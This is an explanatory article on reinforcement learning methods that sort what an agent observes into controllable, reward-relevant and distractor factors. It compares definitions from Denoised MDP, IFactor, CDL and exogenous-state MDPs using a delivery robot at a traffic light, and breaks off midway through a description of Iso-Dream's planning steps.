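# Separating controllable, reward-relevant and distractor factors in reinforcement learning

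## Why would an agent need to separate what it sees by cause?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Many such agents work from camera images, and much of what a camera records is irrelevant to the task. Some researchers therefore sort the contents of the images by cause: what the agent's actions can change, what affects its reward, and what does neither. They hope the agent can then plan with a short description of its surroundings and keep working when the scenery changes.

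### States, actions and world models

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). For a pedestrian at a crossing, the *state* is everything in the scene that affects what happens next, such as the colour of the light and the positions of the cars. Each of these components is a state variable, or factor. The pedestrian picks an *action*, to wait or to walk. A *transition* function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′, given the present state s and the action a. A *reward* function assigns a number to the outcome, high for reaching the far kerb and very low for being hit by a car. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, once the present state and action are known, the earlier history adds no information about the next state.

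A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value. Since value includes future reward, a variable can matter to a decision even if it doesn't affect the reward at the next step.

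A real pedestrian never receives the state itself, only light on the retina. In a *partially observable* MDP the agent gets an observation and has to infer the *latent state*, the underlying state that produced it. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Action-Sufficient State Representation Learning for Control with Structural Constraints*, write such a process as three equations:

- oₜ = f(sₜ, eₜ) for the observation
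- rₜ = g(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, εₜ) for the reward
- sₜ = h(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ηₜ) for the next latent state

Here e, ε and η are independent random noise. The action appears in the second and third equations but not the first, so it affects the picture only by changing the latent state. Huang and colleagues also use a street crossing to show how much smaller the useful part of the state can be than the image. The colour of the light is a single binary variable, whereas even a small colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers. A *state abstraction* is a map from observations or states to a smaller description that the agent uses in their place.

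Some agents also learn a *world model*, which predicts future latent states, and often rewards, from past states and actions, much as a driver pictures what would happen if she braked late. *Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) traces the current approach to David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who showed in 2018 that a small controller could train entirely on sequences imagined by a learned model and then transfer to the real environment. The best-known descendant is Dreamer, from Danijar Hafner and colleagues. Its first version trains the latent state to contain enough information to reconstruct the camera image and to predict the reward. It also trains the state predicted before the image arrives to be close to the state inferred afterwards. The policy then trains on imagined sequences of latent states.

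### What a busy background costs

The trouble starts with requiring the latent state to reconstruct the whole image. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* with an experiment on Cheetah Run, a simulated task in which a two-legged body has to run fast. They trained Dreamer on two versions of the task, one with the plain background and one with natural video playing behind the body, using world models with half, equal and double the original number of parameters for each.

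On the plain background, model size hardly affected the score, so even the smallest model had enough capacity for everything the task required. With the video, scores fell far below that level and rose steadily with model size. The task and the information it required had not changed, and Fu and colleagues concluded that the extra capacity went into describing the background. Their appendix reports that the video replaced 83% of the pixels and that Dreamer's average score fell from 876 to 326 out of a possible 1,000.

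This happens because reconstruction error adds up over all pixels, so an improvement across four fifths of the frame outweighs a sharper drawing of a thin leg. Two observations suggest that a larger model helps with more than picking out a runner in front of moving traffic, which would not require storing the traffic. First, the images that Dreamer reconstructed contained the background video but lost the outline of the body. Second, Dreamer still scored 755 when white noise filled the background. Noise also clutters the picture, but it has no regularities that a compact latent state could hold, which suggests that clutter harms performance most when a model can learn it. Dreamer even did worse with 16 background videos than with 737, possibly because it memorised the 16, as Fu and colleagues suggest.

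This 2021 result comes from an early version of Dreamer with about 10 million parameters. Li repeated the comparison in 2026 on Cheetah Run and two other tasks, using colour video instead of greyscale. Dreamer again did well on plain backgrounds but made no significant progress with the video. Li's study supports the earlier result more than it updates it, because it used the older architecture and only three training runs per setting.

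*StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on newer systems by examining DreamerV3, a later version that handles over 150 tasks with the same settings. In its test scene, the agent's actions change the shape, size and colour of a figure, while the figure's position jumps at random at every step and random video plays behind it. Probes, small models trained to read one attribute off the latent state, recovered the position almost exactly, although the present position doesn't help predict the next one. The latent state's record of the shape, which the agent does control, collapsed over 15 steps of imagination. DreamerV3 therefore still favours whatever fills or moves the pixels, as the first Dreamer did, at least in a scene designed to expose this bias.

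Agents seem able to do without much of the image. The world model in *TaskSense* (2026) reconstructs only the parts that pass an attention filter, and it matched DreamerV3 on nearly all the standard control tasks.

Keeping only what predicts the immediate reward removes the irrelevant detail that image reconstruction retains, but it can also remove information the agent needs to choose actions. Fu and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that earns reward for moving forward. Its centre of mass is enough to predict the reward, yet choosing the next movement may require the full pose of the body. The agent needs a criterion that follows influence through time, from an action to the body and from the body to later reward. Causal graphs can express such a criterion.

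### Graphs, independence and information

In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and an arrow, or edge, from one variable to another means that the first directly causes the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), "direct" means that the influence does not pass through any other variable in the graph, so adding an intermediate variable can remove an edge. A *directed path*, a chain of edges that all point the same way, represents indirect influence.

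To describe an agent, researchers unroll the graph over time, with one copy of each state variable per time step and edges between state variables running from one step to the next. Suppose the crossing has a button. One edge leads from pressing it to the colour of the light a step later, and another leads from the colour to the reward for walking. Pressing the button brings no immediate reward, but a directed path connects it to reward. An advertising screen across the road has an edge to the pedestrian's observation but none to the reward.

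An agent cannot observe the causal graph directly and has only data. Two assumptions about *conditional independence* connect the graph to the data. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one adds no information about the other. For example, once an observer knows the colour of a traffic light, the timer in the control box gives no further help in predicting whether the cars will stop now, so the colour is said to "screen off" the timer from the cars.

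The *Markov condition* states that, given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything except its own effects. It lets a researcher infer an independence in the data from a missing edge in the graph. The Markov assumption in an MDP is the same idea applied to whole states. *Faithfulness* is the converse, that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph rather than from coincidence. It fails when two paths cancel exactly. In a house with a thermostat, for example, cold weather cools the house directly but also warms it by turning on the furnace. If the two effects balance, outdoor and indoor temperature look unrelated although one affects the other.

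For linear models, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof that the parameter values that produce exact cancellation have measure zero, so values drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never produce it. But a thermostat's settings are not random, and a skilled agent likewise compensates for disturbances on purpose, so faithfulness may be least safe to assume in data from a good policy.

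Unlike an observer with only a table of statistics, an agent knows the order of events and can act, and both help it identify causes. If only earlier variables can cause later ones, every combination of values has some chance of occurring, and no relevant variable is hidden, then the Markov condition and an assumption weaker than faithfulness are enough to determine a unique causal graph. When an agent picks its actions at random, as an experimenter assigns a drug by coin flip, nothing else in the scene influences the choice, so whatever later varies with the action must be an effect of it. But an agent that sees through a camera can't assume that no relevant variable is hidden, because the state variables behind the image all are. It has to discover the variables as well as the edges between them.

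*Mutual information* turns these yes-or-no statements into quantities. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty in X, measured in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. The mutual information between X and Y is the difference, H(X) − H(X | Y). If a traffic light is equally likely to be red or green, its entropy is one bit. Seeing whether the cars have stopped removes nearly all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is close to one bit. Mutual information is zero exactly when the variables are independent, and its conditional version is zero exactly when they are conditionally independent. A neural network can therefore be trained to make variables more or less dependent by raising or lowering an estimate of it. But mutual information is symmetric, so finding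 out whether the light affects the cars or the cars affect the light requires knowing the time order or intervening.

### Four kinds of information

We can sort the parts of a scene by both whether the agent's actions affect them and whether they affect the reward. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduces the resulting grid with an example. Someone wakes up and wants as much sunlight in the room as possible. Opening the curtain startles a bird resting nearby. The weather happens to be fine, and a plane crosses the sky in the distance.

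| | Affects the sunlight in the room | Does not affect it |
|---|---|---|
| **The person's actions can change it** | Curtain | Bird |
| **The person's actions cannot change it** | Weather | Plane |

The rows show *controllability*, which is whether the agent's actions affect a thing, though methods differ on whether indirect or delayed effects count. The columns show *reward relevance*, which is whether a causal path leads from the thing to present or future reward. An object's cell depends on the agent's goal, so the bird would move one column to the left if the agent were a birdwatcher.

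Wang and colleagues built a robot task that includes all four combinations of controllable or uncontrollable and reward-relevant or irrelevant factors. A robot arm has to press a green button that turns a television picture greener, and the reward depends partly on how green the picture is. The arm, the button and the green tint are controllable and reward-relevant. Loose blocks on the desk are controllable but irrelevant. The robot can't control the television programme, but the programme affects the reward because some scenes are greener than others. Flickering lamps and a shaking camera are uncontrollable and irrelevant.

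The same pixels can also move from one category to another. In Cheetah Run, the background video is normally uncontrollable and irrelevant to reward. In one of their variants, Wang and colleagues let the brightness of a patch of the video disturb the speed sensor from which the simulator computes the reward. The video became reward-relevant but looked the same, so training a model only to redraw frames gives it no signal for learning the difference. Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) make this point in *CausalDreamer* about a recent world model with 350 million parameters. The part that compresses its video frames trains without actions or rewards, so it has no explicit means of separating the four kinds of information. They add the four groups afterwards, using extra networks that receive actions and rewards.

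Wang and colleagues argue that in the bedroom example, only the curtain matters for choosing an action. Better weather means more sunlight, but opening the curtain is the best plan in any weather, so the agent can ignore the weather. It can also ignore the plane, and the bird too as long as sunlight is the only goal.

The same is not true of everything in the weather's cell. Wang and colleagues give wind for a sailor and traffic lights for a driver as examples of things an agent cannot control but must not ignore. An agent that discards the bird will have to learn about it from scratch if the next task involves birds. But keeping everything brings back the crowded model of Cheetah Run. Which cells can an agent drop, and what does it lose by dropping them?

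## What do different methods mean by "controllable" and "relevant"?

Researchers use "controllable" and "relevant" in several senses, so two methods can classify the same factor differently. For example, one definition can group a traffic light with a robot's own position, while another groups it with the advertising across the road.

A delivery robot waits at a kerb. At each time step it stays put or rolls forward one metre, and it also turns its headlamp on or off. Five state variables describe the scene:

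- the robot's position, which changes within the step in which the robot rolls
- a traffic light on a timer, which decides whether being on the road costs the robot reward but does not physically stop it
- the headlamp, which changes the camera image and nothing else
- an advertising screen, which runs by itself and also changes only the image
- the weather, which adds a bonus to the reward on sunny days, whatever the robot does

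The reward is the sum of three terms:

r = delivery(position) − penalty(position, light) + bonus(weather)

The penalty applies only when the robot is on the road and the light is red, so computing it takes both variables.

### Definitions that use the reward

Denoised MDP, the method that Wang and colleagues illustrate with the curtain and the bird, splits the state into three parts, x, y and z:

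- p(x′ | x, a) for the next x
- p(y′ | y) for the next y
- p(z′ | x′, y′, z, a) for the next z
- r = r₁(x′) + r₂(y′) for the reward

Here y evolves independently, does not influence x, and adds its own term to the reward. Everything may influence z, but z influences only itself. Anything that fits neither description must go into x.

The robot's position belongs in x, because the action changes it and the reward depends on it. The headlamp belongs in z and the weather in y. The screen can go in either y or z, since y is allowed to contribute nothing to the reward.

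The traffic light belongs in x with the position, even though it runs on a timer and the agent can't control it. It can't go into y because the penalty applies only when the agent is on the road and the light is red, so the reward can't be split into one term for the position plus another for the light. It can't go into z because it affects the reward. Wang and colleagues describe x in words as the information that is both controllable and reward-relevant, but their equations also put into x an uncontrollable variable whose effect on reward depends on what the agent does.

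*Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents IFactor, a method that sorts variables into four types by whether they are controllable and whether they are reward-relevant. In its causal graph, a variable is controllable if an edge leads to it from the last action, and reward-relevant if a directed path leads from it to present or future reward. In the paper's driving example, the car's speed and position are both controllable and reward-relevant, surrounding vehicles and the weather are only reward-relevant, the choice of music is only controllable, and the remote scenery is neither.

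For the delivery robot, the position has both an edge from the action and a path to the reward, the headlamp has only the edge, and the screen has neither. The light and the weather are of the same type because both have a path to the reward but no edge from the action. Denoised MDP distinguishes them by whether their effect on the reward is a separate term in a sum, which a path does not show.

IFactor also lets uncontrollable variables respond to controllable ones. Liu and colleagues call Denoised MDP's independent processes overly restrictive because a driver who cuts into a lane forces the surrounding cars to yield or block. Denoised MDP cannot put cars that react to the driver in y, but it can put them in x. It can therefore still describe traffic, so the objection is mainly that x becomes larger.

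### Definitions that use only the dynamics

The other two definitions classify variables without looking at the reward. One comes from Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL), which Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, a different group from the one behind Denoised MDP, developed for settings where the state variables are already known. CDL has three classes:

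- *Controllable* variables are the descendants of the action, meaning that a directed path leads to them from the action over any number of steps.
- *Action-relevant* variables are ancestors of controllable variables that are not controllable themselves.
- *Action-irrelevant* variables are all the rest.

In the paper's example, a robot faces two doors and a wall clock. The doors are controllable, an obstacle that may block a door is action-relevant, and the clock is action-irrelevant. CDL's abstraction omits only the action-irrelevant variables.

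By these definitions, the delivery robot's headlamp is controllable, just like its position. The light, the screen and the weather are action-irrelevant. A sensible robot waits at red, so the light can influence its position, but only through the robot's own decision. CDL does not count this influence because its graph contains only edges from the present state and action to the next state, and none into the action. The light would become action-relevant if it lowered a barrier that blocked the robot's way.

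The other reward-free definition is the exogenous block Markov decision process, or Ex-BMDP, which Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*. They picture an agent walking past a pond, where ducks, ripples and changing sunlight fill the image but have nothing to do with the walk. The latent state has an *endogenous* part s and an *exogenous* part e, with separate transitions:

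T(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · T(e′ | e)

The action affects only the transition of s, and neither part influences the other. The two parts must also start out independent. "Block" refers to the further condition that two different latent states never produce the same observation, so a single image determines both s and e. At the crossing, every camera frame would have to show the colour of the light, and the condition would fail if a parked lorry hid the light.

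The robot's position and headlamp are endogenous because they respond to the action. The light, the screen and the weather can all be exogenous. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) uses "endogenous" more broadly than "controllable", to include whatever affects the agent's control, such as an obstacle in the way of a robot arm. The endogenous state thus roughly corresponds to CDL's controllable and action-relevant variables together.

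The correspondence fails when one outside process affects both the robot and something useless. Suppose gusts of wind push the robot and also move a flag. In CDL, the wind is action-relevant and the flag is action-irrelevant. In an Ex-BMDP, the wind has to be endogenous because it changes the robot's position. The flag then has to be endogenous too, because it depends on the wind and the exogenous part cannot depend on the endogenous state s. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in Denoised MDP, where a process that drives both signal and noise can force the process, the signal and the noise into x.

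Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen's *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses an older definition of "exogenous" that is looser than the Ex-BMDP's, as Lamb and colleagues note. Its exogenous variables may influence the endogenous ones, so the wind would count as exogenous even though it pushes the robot.

### The crossing under all four definitions

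The table assumes the smallest possible x for Denoised MDP and the smallest possible endogenous state for the Ex-BMDP.

| | Denoised MDP | IFactor | CDL | Ex-BMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Position** | x | Controllable, reward-relevant | Controllable | Endogenous |
| **Traffic light** | x | Uncontrollable, reward-relevant | Action-irrelevant | Exogenous |
| **Headlamp** | z | Controllable, reward-irrelevant | Controllable | Endogenous |
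| **Advertising screen** | y or z | Uncontrollable, reward-irrelevant | Action-irrelevant | Exogenous |
| **Weather** | y | Uncontrollable, reward-relevant | Action-irrelevant | Exogenous |

The definitions largely agree on the position and the screen but differ on the headlamp, the light and the weather. Denoised MDP groups the light with the position and separates out the headlamp, while CDL and the Ex-BMDP group the headlamp with the position and separate out the light. Only Denoised MDP and IFactor distinguish the weather from the screen, and IFactor doesn't distinguish the weather from the light. The labels alone aren't enough to determine whether the robot can safely ignore the light or the weather.

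The table needs the assumption about size because the equations allow more than one split. In Denoised MDP, x could hold the entire state and leave y and z empty, so Wang and colleagues look for the x that has the least mutual information with the full state, given the actions. The Ex-BMDP equation also holds if everything is endogenous and the exogenous part is a constant. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) therefore looks for the split with the fewest endogenous states, although that split may not be unique.

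Levine, Stone and Zhang also drop the requirement that s and e start out independent. They construct a process with ten observable states in which five endogenous states are enough to describe everything the agent can influence. The starting values of s and e are correlated in this smaller split, so requiring independence would leave only the trivial split, in which all ten states are endogenous. Similarly, if a dispatcher at the crossing placed the robot at the kerb whenever the light was green and further back whenever it was red, the light could not be exogenous under the original definition, even though the robot still could not change it. Dropping the requirement seems right if the purpose is to describe control, since a correlation at the start gives the agent no influence over the light.

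IFactor and CDL do not have this problem once the variables and the graph are known, because each variable then has exactly one label.

### Does affecting the reward make a variable endogenous?

Whether the light counts as exogenous in the Ex-BMDP column depends on how literally one reads the definition. Efroni and colleagues introduce the exogenous state as something that does not affect the agent's task, but their formal definition restricts only the transitions and the starting state, so under it the light is exogenous. They also say which planning algorithm to use when the reward depends on the exogenous state.

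*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) closes this gap with a related model, the ExoMDP, in which the reward depends only on endogenous variables. The agent observes a list of state variables instead of an image. The light must therefore be endogenous even though the robot can't affect it, and so must the weather, because its bonus is part of the reward. Both variables change columns, although the crossing is the same.

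*DMC-VB* (2024), a benchmark for control from video with visual distractors, also assumes that exogenous variables in an Ex-BMDP affect neither the agent nor the reward. For autonomous driving, it classifies all vehicles, agents and obstacles as endogenous and the background scenery as exogenous. Liu and colleagues classify the surrounding vehicles as uncontrollable. The two descriptions are compatible because the benchmark's "endogenous" category includes things that matter to the driver, whether or not the driver can control them.

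"Exogenous" can include more than the background. *DMC-VB* counts the camera viewpoint and the colour of the agent's own body as exogenous for its simulated robots. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the Ex-BMDP to study models that infer actions from unlabelled video, and defines the minimal endogenous state as the information necessary to control the agent. One experiment compares recordings of the same movement with different simulated robot bodies, and treats the body as the exogenous state.

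IFactor's notion of relevance is also ambiguous, since it can refer to the graph or to the data. Liu and colleagues prove that, under the Markov condition and faithfulness, a statistical test identifies the reward-relevant variables. A variable passes if it carries information about the discounted sum of future rewards once the recent actions and the previous reward-relevant variables are known. They then trained IFactor on the robot task with the green button and the television.

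In this task a path leads from the picture's green tint to the reward, yet IFactor classed the tint as controllable but reward-irrelevant. Liu and colleagues reply that this fits their definition, because the tint is independent of the reward given that the arm is pressing the button. That reasoning fits a test of conditional independence better than it fits the existence of a path to the reward. If the button fully determines the tint, the tint has no variation of its own that the test could detect, and faithfulness fails. A variable that causes the reward can therefore be classed as irrelevant when another variable already predicts that variable's value.

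### Control in one step or eventually

The definitions also differ on how soon an action must take effect. Liu and colleagues trained IFactor on a version of cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. They added a second cart-pole that moves at random and a green light that the agent can brighten or dim without affecting the reward. After training, they varied one group of latent variables at a time and watched what changed in the reconstructed image:

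- The controllable, reward-relevant group changed the position of the cart.
- The uncontrollable, reward-relevant group changed the angle of the pole.
- The controllable, reward-irrelevant group changed the greenness of the light.
- The uncontrollable, reward-irrelevant group changed the second cart-pole.

Liu and colleagues classify the pole's angle as uncontrollable, even though the task is to control it. They explain that the force acts on the cart in the current step and influences the angle only in the next, so no edge leads from the last action to the angle. They use "controllable" to mean controllable in one step, so their uncontrollable variables include some that the agent can influence after a delay and some that it can never influence.

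CDL uses essentially the same test, drawing an edge from the action to a variable if the variable's next value depends on the action given the present state. But it also counts a variable as controllable if the action affects it only through other variables, so the pole's angle is controllable. The angle is also endogenous in an Ex-BMDP and part of x in Denoised MDP.

The cart-pole result illustrates the one-step definition, but it is weaker evidence that IFactor can apply it cleanly. The true cart position predicted 74% of the variation in its own group of latent variables, and the true pole angle predicted 80% in its own. But each also predicted more than half of the variation in the other's group. When Liu and colleagues merged the two groups, the figure rose to 93%, so IFactor separated reward-relevant factors from distractors more cleanly than it separated the cart from the pole.

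The correct labels are debatable too. Liu and colleagues chose them for this task and note that real variables can be hard to categorise. Elsewhere they classify some position information as uncontrollable within one step, because the previous position and velocity determine it. The same argument could apply to the cart's position, since a force changes the cart's velocity first.

The action has an edge to the delivery robot's position only because the robot rolls a full metre within one time step. If the action set the motor's power instead, the edge would lead to the robot's speed, and the position would change one step later. IFactor would then classify the position as uncontrollable and reward-relevant, like the traffic light. A longer time step could restore the edge to the position. The other three definitions would not change how they classify the position, because they include delayed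 influence.

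## When can an agent ignore what it cannot control?

The delivery robot at the kerb controls neither the traffic light nor the weather, and both affect its reward. It can ignore the weather without reducing its reward, but it must keep track of the light.

### The light and the weather

Suppose the light is green half the time. Crossing gives a reward of +1 on green and −10 on red, and waiting gives 0. A robot that sees the light crosses on green and waits on red, so its average reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A robot that can't see the light has to do the same thing in both cases. Crossing would average 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5, so it waits and gets 0, which is 0.5 less per decision than the robot that sees the light gets.

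Now add a bonus of 2 on sunny days, whatever the robot does:

| | Cross | Wait | Advantage of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Green, sunny** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Green, cloudy** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Red, sunny** | −8 | 2 | −10 |
| **Red, cloudy** | −10 | 0 | −10 |

The robot needs only the last column to choose an action, and the weather never changes that column. A weather bonus of 1,000 would not change it either, although the weather would then account for nearly all the variation in reward. How well a variable predicts the reward is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent needs it.

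A variable can also matter even if it rarely changes. If the light is green 95% of the time, a robot that can't see it does best to cross every time, for an average reward of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45. A robot that can see it averages 0.95, so seeing the light still adds 0.5 even though red is rare.

Uncontrollable variables like the light are common in business. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) considers operations research problems in which the exogenous state includes variables such as demand, arrivals or prices. A shop has little influence over demand, but it would order stock badly if it ignored demand.

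### Why an additive variable drops out

The weather is an instance of a general rule. Let the state have two parts, x and y, as in Denoised MDP. Suppose that y evolves by itself, that y does not affect x, and that the reward is a sum, r_x(x′) + r_y(y′). Write Q(x, y, a) for the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. With one decision left,

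Q₁(x, y, a) = E[r_x(x′) | x, a] + E[r_y(y′) | y]

The action appears only in the first term, so the best action depends only on x. The value of the state under that action is then also a sum, U₁(x) + W₁(y). With two decisions left, the agent adds the discounted value of the state it will reach:

Q₂(x, y, a) = E[r_x(x′) + γU₁(x′) | x, a] + E[r_y(y′) + γW₁(y′) | y]

Again the action appears only in the first term. The same step works for any number of decisions, which gives

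Q(x, y, a) = Q_x(x, a) + V_y(y)

Changing y raises or lowers the value of every action by the same amount, so it never changes which action is best.

Each assumption is necessary for this argument. If the action could influence y, the second term would also depend on the action. If y affected x, the first term would depend on y, as it does when wind pushes a sailing boat. And if the reward were not a sum, the two terms could not be separated. If it were a sum, the advantage of crossing would be the same for every value of y, but the light changes it from 1 to −10.

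The argument also assumes that the agent maximises its *expected* reward. Suppose instead that a robot can't see the light and only needs to finish with at least 1 point. On a sunny day it should wait, because the bonus is enough. On a cloudy day it should risk crossing. The reward is the same as before, but the robot now has to check the weather to decide whether to cross.

An agent cannot ignore a variable just because it is exogenous. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that any discrete MDP whose rewards take finitely many values can be rewritten as one with exogenous inputs. This is possible because those inputs are allowed to influence everything else. The agent can ignore the weather because the weather does not influence the other variables and its bonus is a separate term in the reward.

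### Removing a reward but keeping the variable

*Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* relaxes one of these assumptions and reaches a weaker conclusion. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen let the exogenous part y influence the rest of the state, and they split the reward into r_exo(y) + r_end(x, y, a). They prove that the value splits in the same way:

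V(x, y) = V_exo(y) + V_end(x, y)

Any policy that is optimal for the endogenous reward r_end is also optimal for the full reward. But y is still an input to V_end, so the agent may need to observe it. At the crossing, the robot can therefore subtract the weather bonus from its reward while still watching the light.

The subtraction is useful because exogenous rewards add noise to learning. The researchers' motivating example is a mobile phone network in which the agent sets the signal threshold at which users can switch frequency bands. The reward is minus the percentage of users with low bandwidth. That percentage rises and falls with demand, which depends on things like news and traffic accidents. The agent therefore needs many trials of a new setting to average out these swings and see the setting's effect.

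How much the subtraction helps depends on the variance of the *return*, the total discounted reward in one trial. To estimate a policy's average return to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of a larger error, a standard bound requires Var(return) / (δε²) trials. The variance of the full return is

Var(B_exo + B_end) = Var(B_exo) + Var(B_end) + 2 Cov(B_exo, B_end)

where B_exo and B_end are the exogenous and endogenous returns. Removing the exogenous reward lowers the bound exactly when Var(B_exo) > −2 Cov(B_exo, B_end). The weather bonus is independent of the robot's deliveries, so the covariance is zero and removing the bonus always helps. It can hurt only if the two returns tend to move in opposite directions and partly cancel, because the sum is then steadier than the endogenous return alone.

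Often nobody knows in advance which variables are exogenous, so Dietterich and colleagues search recorded transitions for linear combinations of the state variables whose next values depend only on their own present values, not on the action or the rest of the state. Conditional mutual information would be the ideal test of this, but it is hard to use as a constraint, so they use a partial correlation instead. Their *global* algorithm looks for a whole set of combinations at once, starting with as many as there are state variables and trying smaller sets until one passes. Their faster *stepwise* algorithm adds one combination at a time. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the reward from the exogenous combinations, and train the agent on the residual.

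If y is exogenous, subtracting any function of y from the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so an inaccurate regression only removes less noise. Mistaking a controllable variable for an exogenous one is more serious, because the subtraction would then remove reward that the agent can influence.

The researchers tested both algorithms with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. They built a simulator of the phone network from five days of hourly data on 105 cells. The agent converged in 165 steps with either algorithm. By then, an agent trained on the full reward had made 73% of the same improvement, and it needed another 90 steps to make the rest. Both algorithms also clearly beat training on the full reward in an artificial problem with 15 exogenous and 15 endogenous variables.

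A third test deliberately violated the variance condition, with an exogenous return variance of 0.235, below the required 0.388. As predicted, an agent given the true split learned more slowly than one trained on the full reward. The two discovery algorithms still kept pace with the full-reward agent, because they found further exogenous structure that the researchers had not noticed when designing the problem. In both artificial problems, the agents were still far from the optimal policy when training stopped, so these tests show an effect only on early learning.

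In *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (2023), George Trimponias and Thomas Dietterich extended the earlier work and proved that their discovery algorithms are correct when the state is a linear mixture of exogenous and endogenous variables. The proof doesn't apply to camera images, because their pixels are not a linear mixture of variables such as the robot's position and the colour of the light.

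### Do IFactor and Denoised MDP disagree?

Liu and colleagues present IFactor as a challenge to Denoised MDP's conclusion that an agent needs only variables that are both controllable and reward-relevant. They object that Denoised MDP can remove uncontrollable influences on reward only when these are additive, and that it chooses actions from the controllable, reward-relevant variables (x) alone, which they call generally insufficient. How well these objections hold depends on whether they are applied to Denoised MDP's stated conclusion, its equations or the network it trains.

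Wang and colleagues open their paper by saying that the best actions depend only on controllable, reward-relevant information and that everything else is a noise distractor. A traffic light is a counterexample, because a driver can't control it but still needs to respond to it. Later in the paper, they allow for such cases by restricting the claim to variables that affect the reward additively.

The curtain example does not quite fit that restriction. The sunlight in a room is closer to a product of the weather and the curtain's position than a sum, because a closed curtain blocks the light on bright and dull days alike. The advantage of opening the curtain therefore depends on the weather, so the weather would be part of x under the equations. The person can still ignore it, because opening the curtain is best in any weather. But if an open curtain also let out heat, opening it might be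 worthwhile only on bright days. An additive reward is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, to make an uncontrollable variable safe to ignore.

The objection fails against the equations because they require the light to be in x, so a policy that receives x also receives the light. IFactor's policy input contains every reward-relevant variable, so at the crossing it includes the weather, which the policy doesn't need. Liu and colleagues describe this input as the minimal set of variables sufficient for policy learning, but that description fits predicting future reward, where the weather helps, better than choosing an action.

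It is harder to judge whether the trained network will keep the light. Denoised MDP's training penalises information in x more heavily than information in y or z, to keep x small. If the light rarely affected the reward, the network might lower its total penalty by leaving the light out of x and predicting the reward slightly less well. A model can therefore discard the light in practice, although the equations require keeping it.

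Liu and colleagues' comparison of the two methods doesn't settle whether this happens. In RoboDesk, the task with the robot arm and the television, the best plan is to press the green button whatever programme is on, and IFactor and Denoised MDP performed about equally well. On three simulated movement tasks, each with and without distractors, IFactor had the higher average score in every version. In one of these, Reacher, an arm reaches for a target whose position changes between episodes. The target's position works like the light, because the agent can't change it but has to know it. Even without distractors, IFactor scored 924 on Reacher against 686 for Denoised MDP, which could be because Denoised MDP left some information about the target out of x. But IFactor also led, by less, on the plain versions of the running and walking tasks, which have no such variable, so its lead on Reacher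 may have another cause. The scores alone are not enough to determine what x contained.

Liu and colleagues tested their claim more directly by training new policies on different parts of IFactor's latent state in RoboDesk. They kept the learned representation and gave each policy a different combination of the four blocks:

- The policy with both reward-relevant blocks, controllable and uncontrollable, did best.
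- A policy with only the controllable, reward-relevant block did worse, as did one with only the reward-irrelevant blocks.
- Policies that received reward-irrelevant blocks on top of the two reward-relevant ones also did worse.

The second result shows that IFactor's controllable block holds too little information to act on, but it doesn't show the same of Denoised MDP's x, because IFactor's one-step definition of "controllable" excludes some information about the agent's own position. When Liu and colleagues reconstructed images of the movement tasks from individual blocks, the controllable, reward-relevant block captured the agent's movement only partly, while the two reward-relevant blocks together captured it precisely. The weaker RoboDesk policy may therefore have lacked information about part of the robot arm, which Denoised MDP would keep in x.

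The third result is easier to interpret. With the extra blocks added, the policy still received all the information it had before, but its score fell. Irrelevant inputs therefore made learning harder even after the model had compressed the image.

### Forecasting what the agent cannot control

Even when an agent cannot ignore an uncontrollable variable, it can forecast the variable once and use that forecast to compare every plan, provided the variable's future is the same whatever the agent does. This structure also makes learning easier in theory. In *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026) prove that when an algorithm exploits it, only the size of the exogenous state space appears in the leading terms of the bound on regret, the reward lost while learning.

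Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Iso-Dream*, apply the idea to driving from camera images. Their world model is a version of Dreamer with separate branches for what responds to actions, what moves by itself and what stays still. Call the controllable latent state c and the uncontrollable one u. The first branch predicts the next c from the present c and the action, and the second predicts the next u from the present u alone. To choose an action, the agent proceeds in three steps:

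1. It runs the second branch forward to forecast u for the next τ steps.
2. It compares c with the present u and each forecast, and gives more weight to those that match c more closely.
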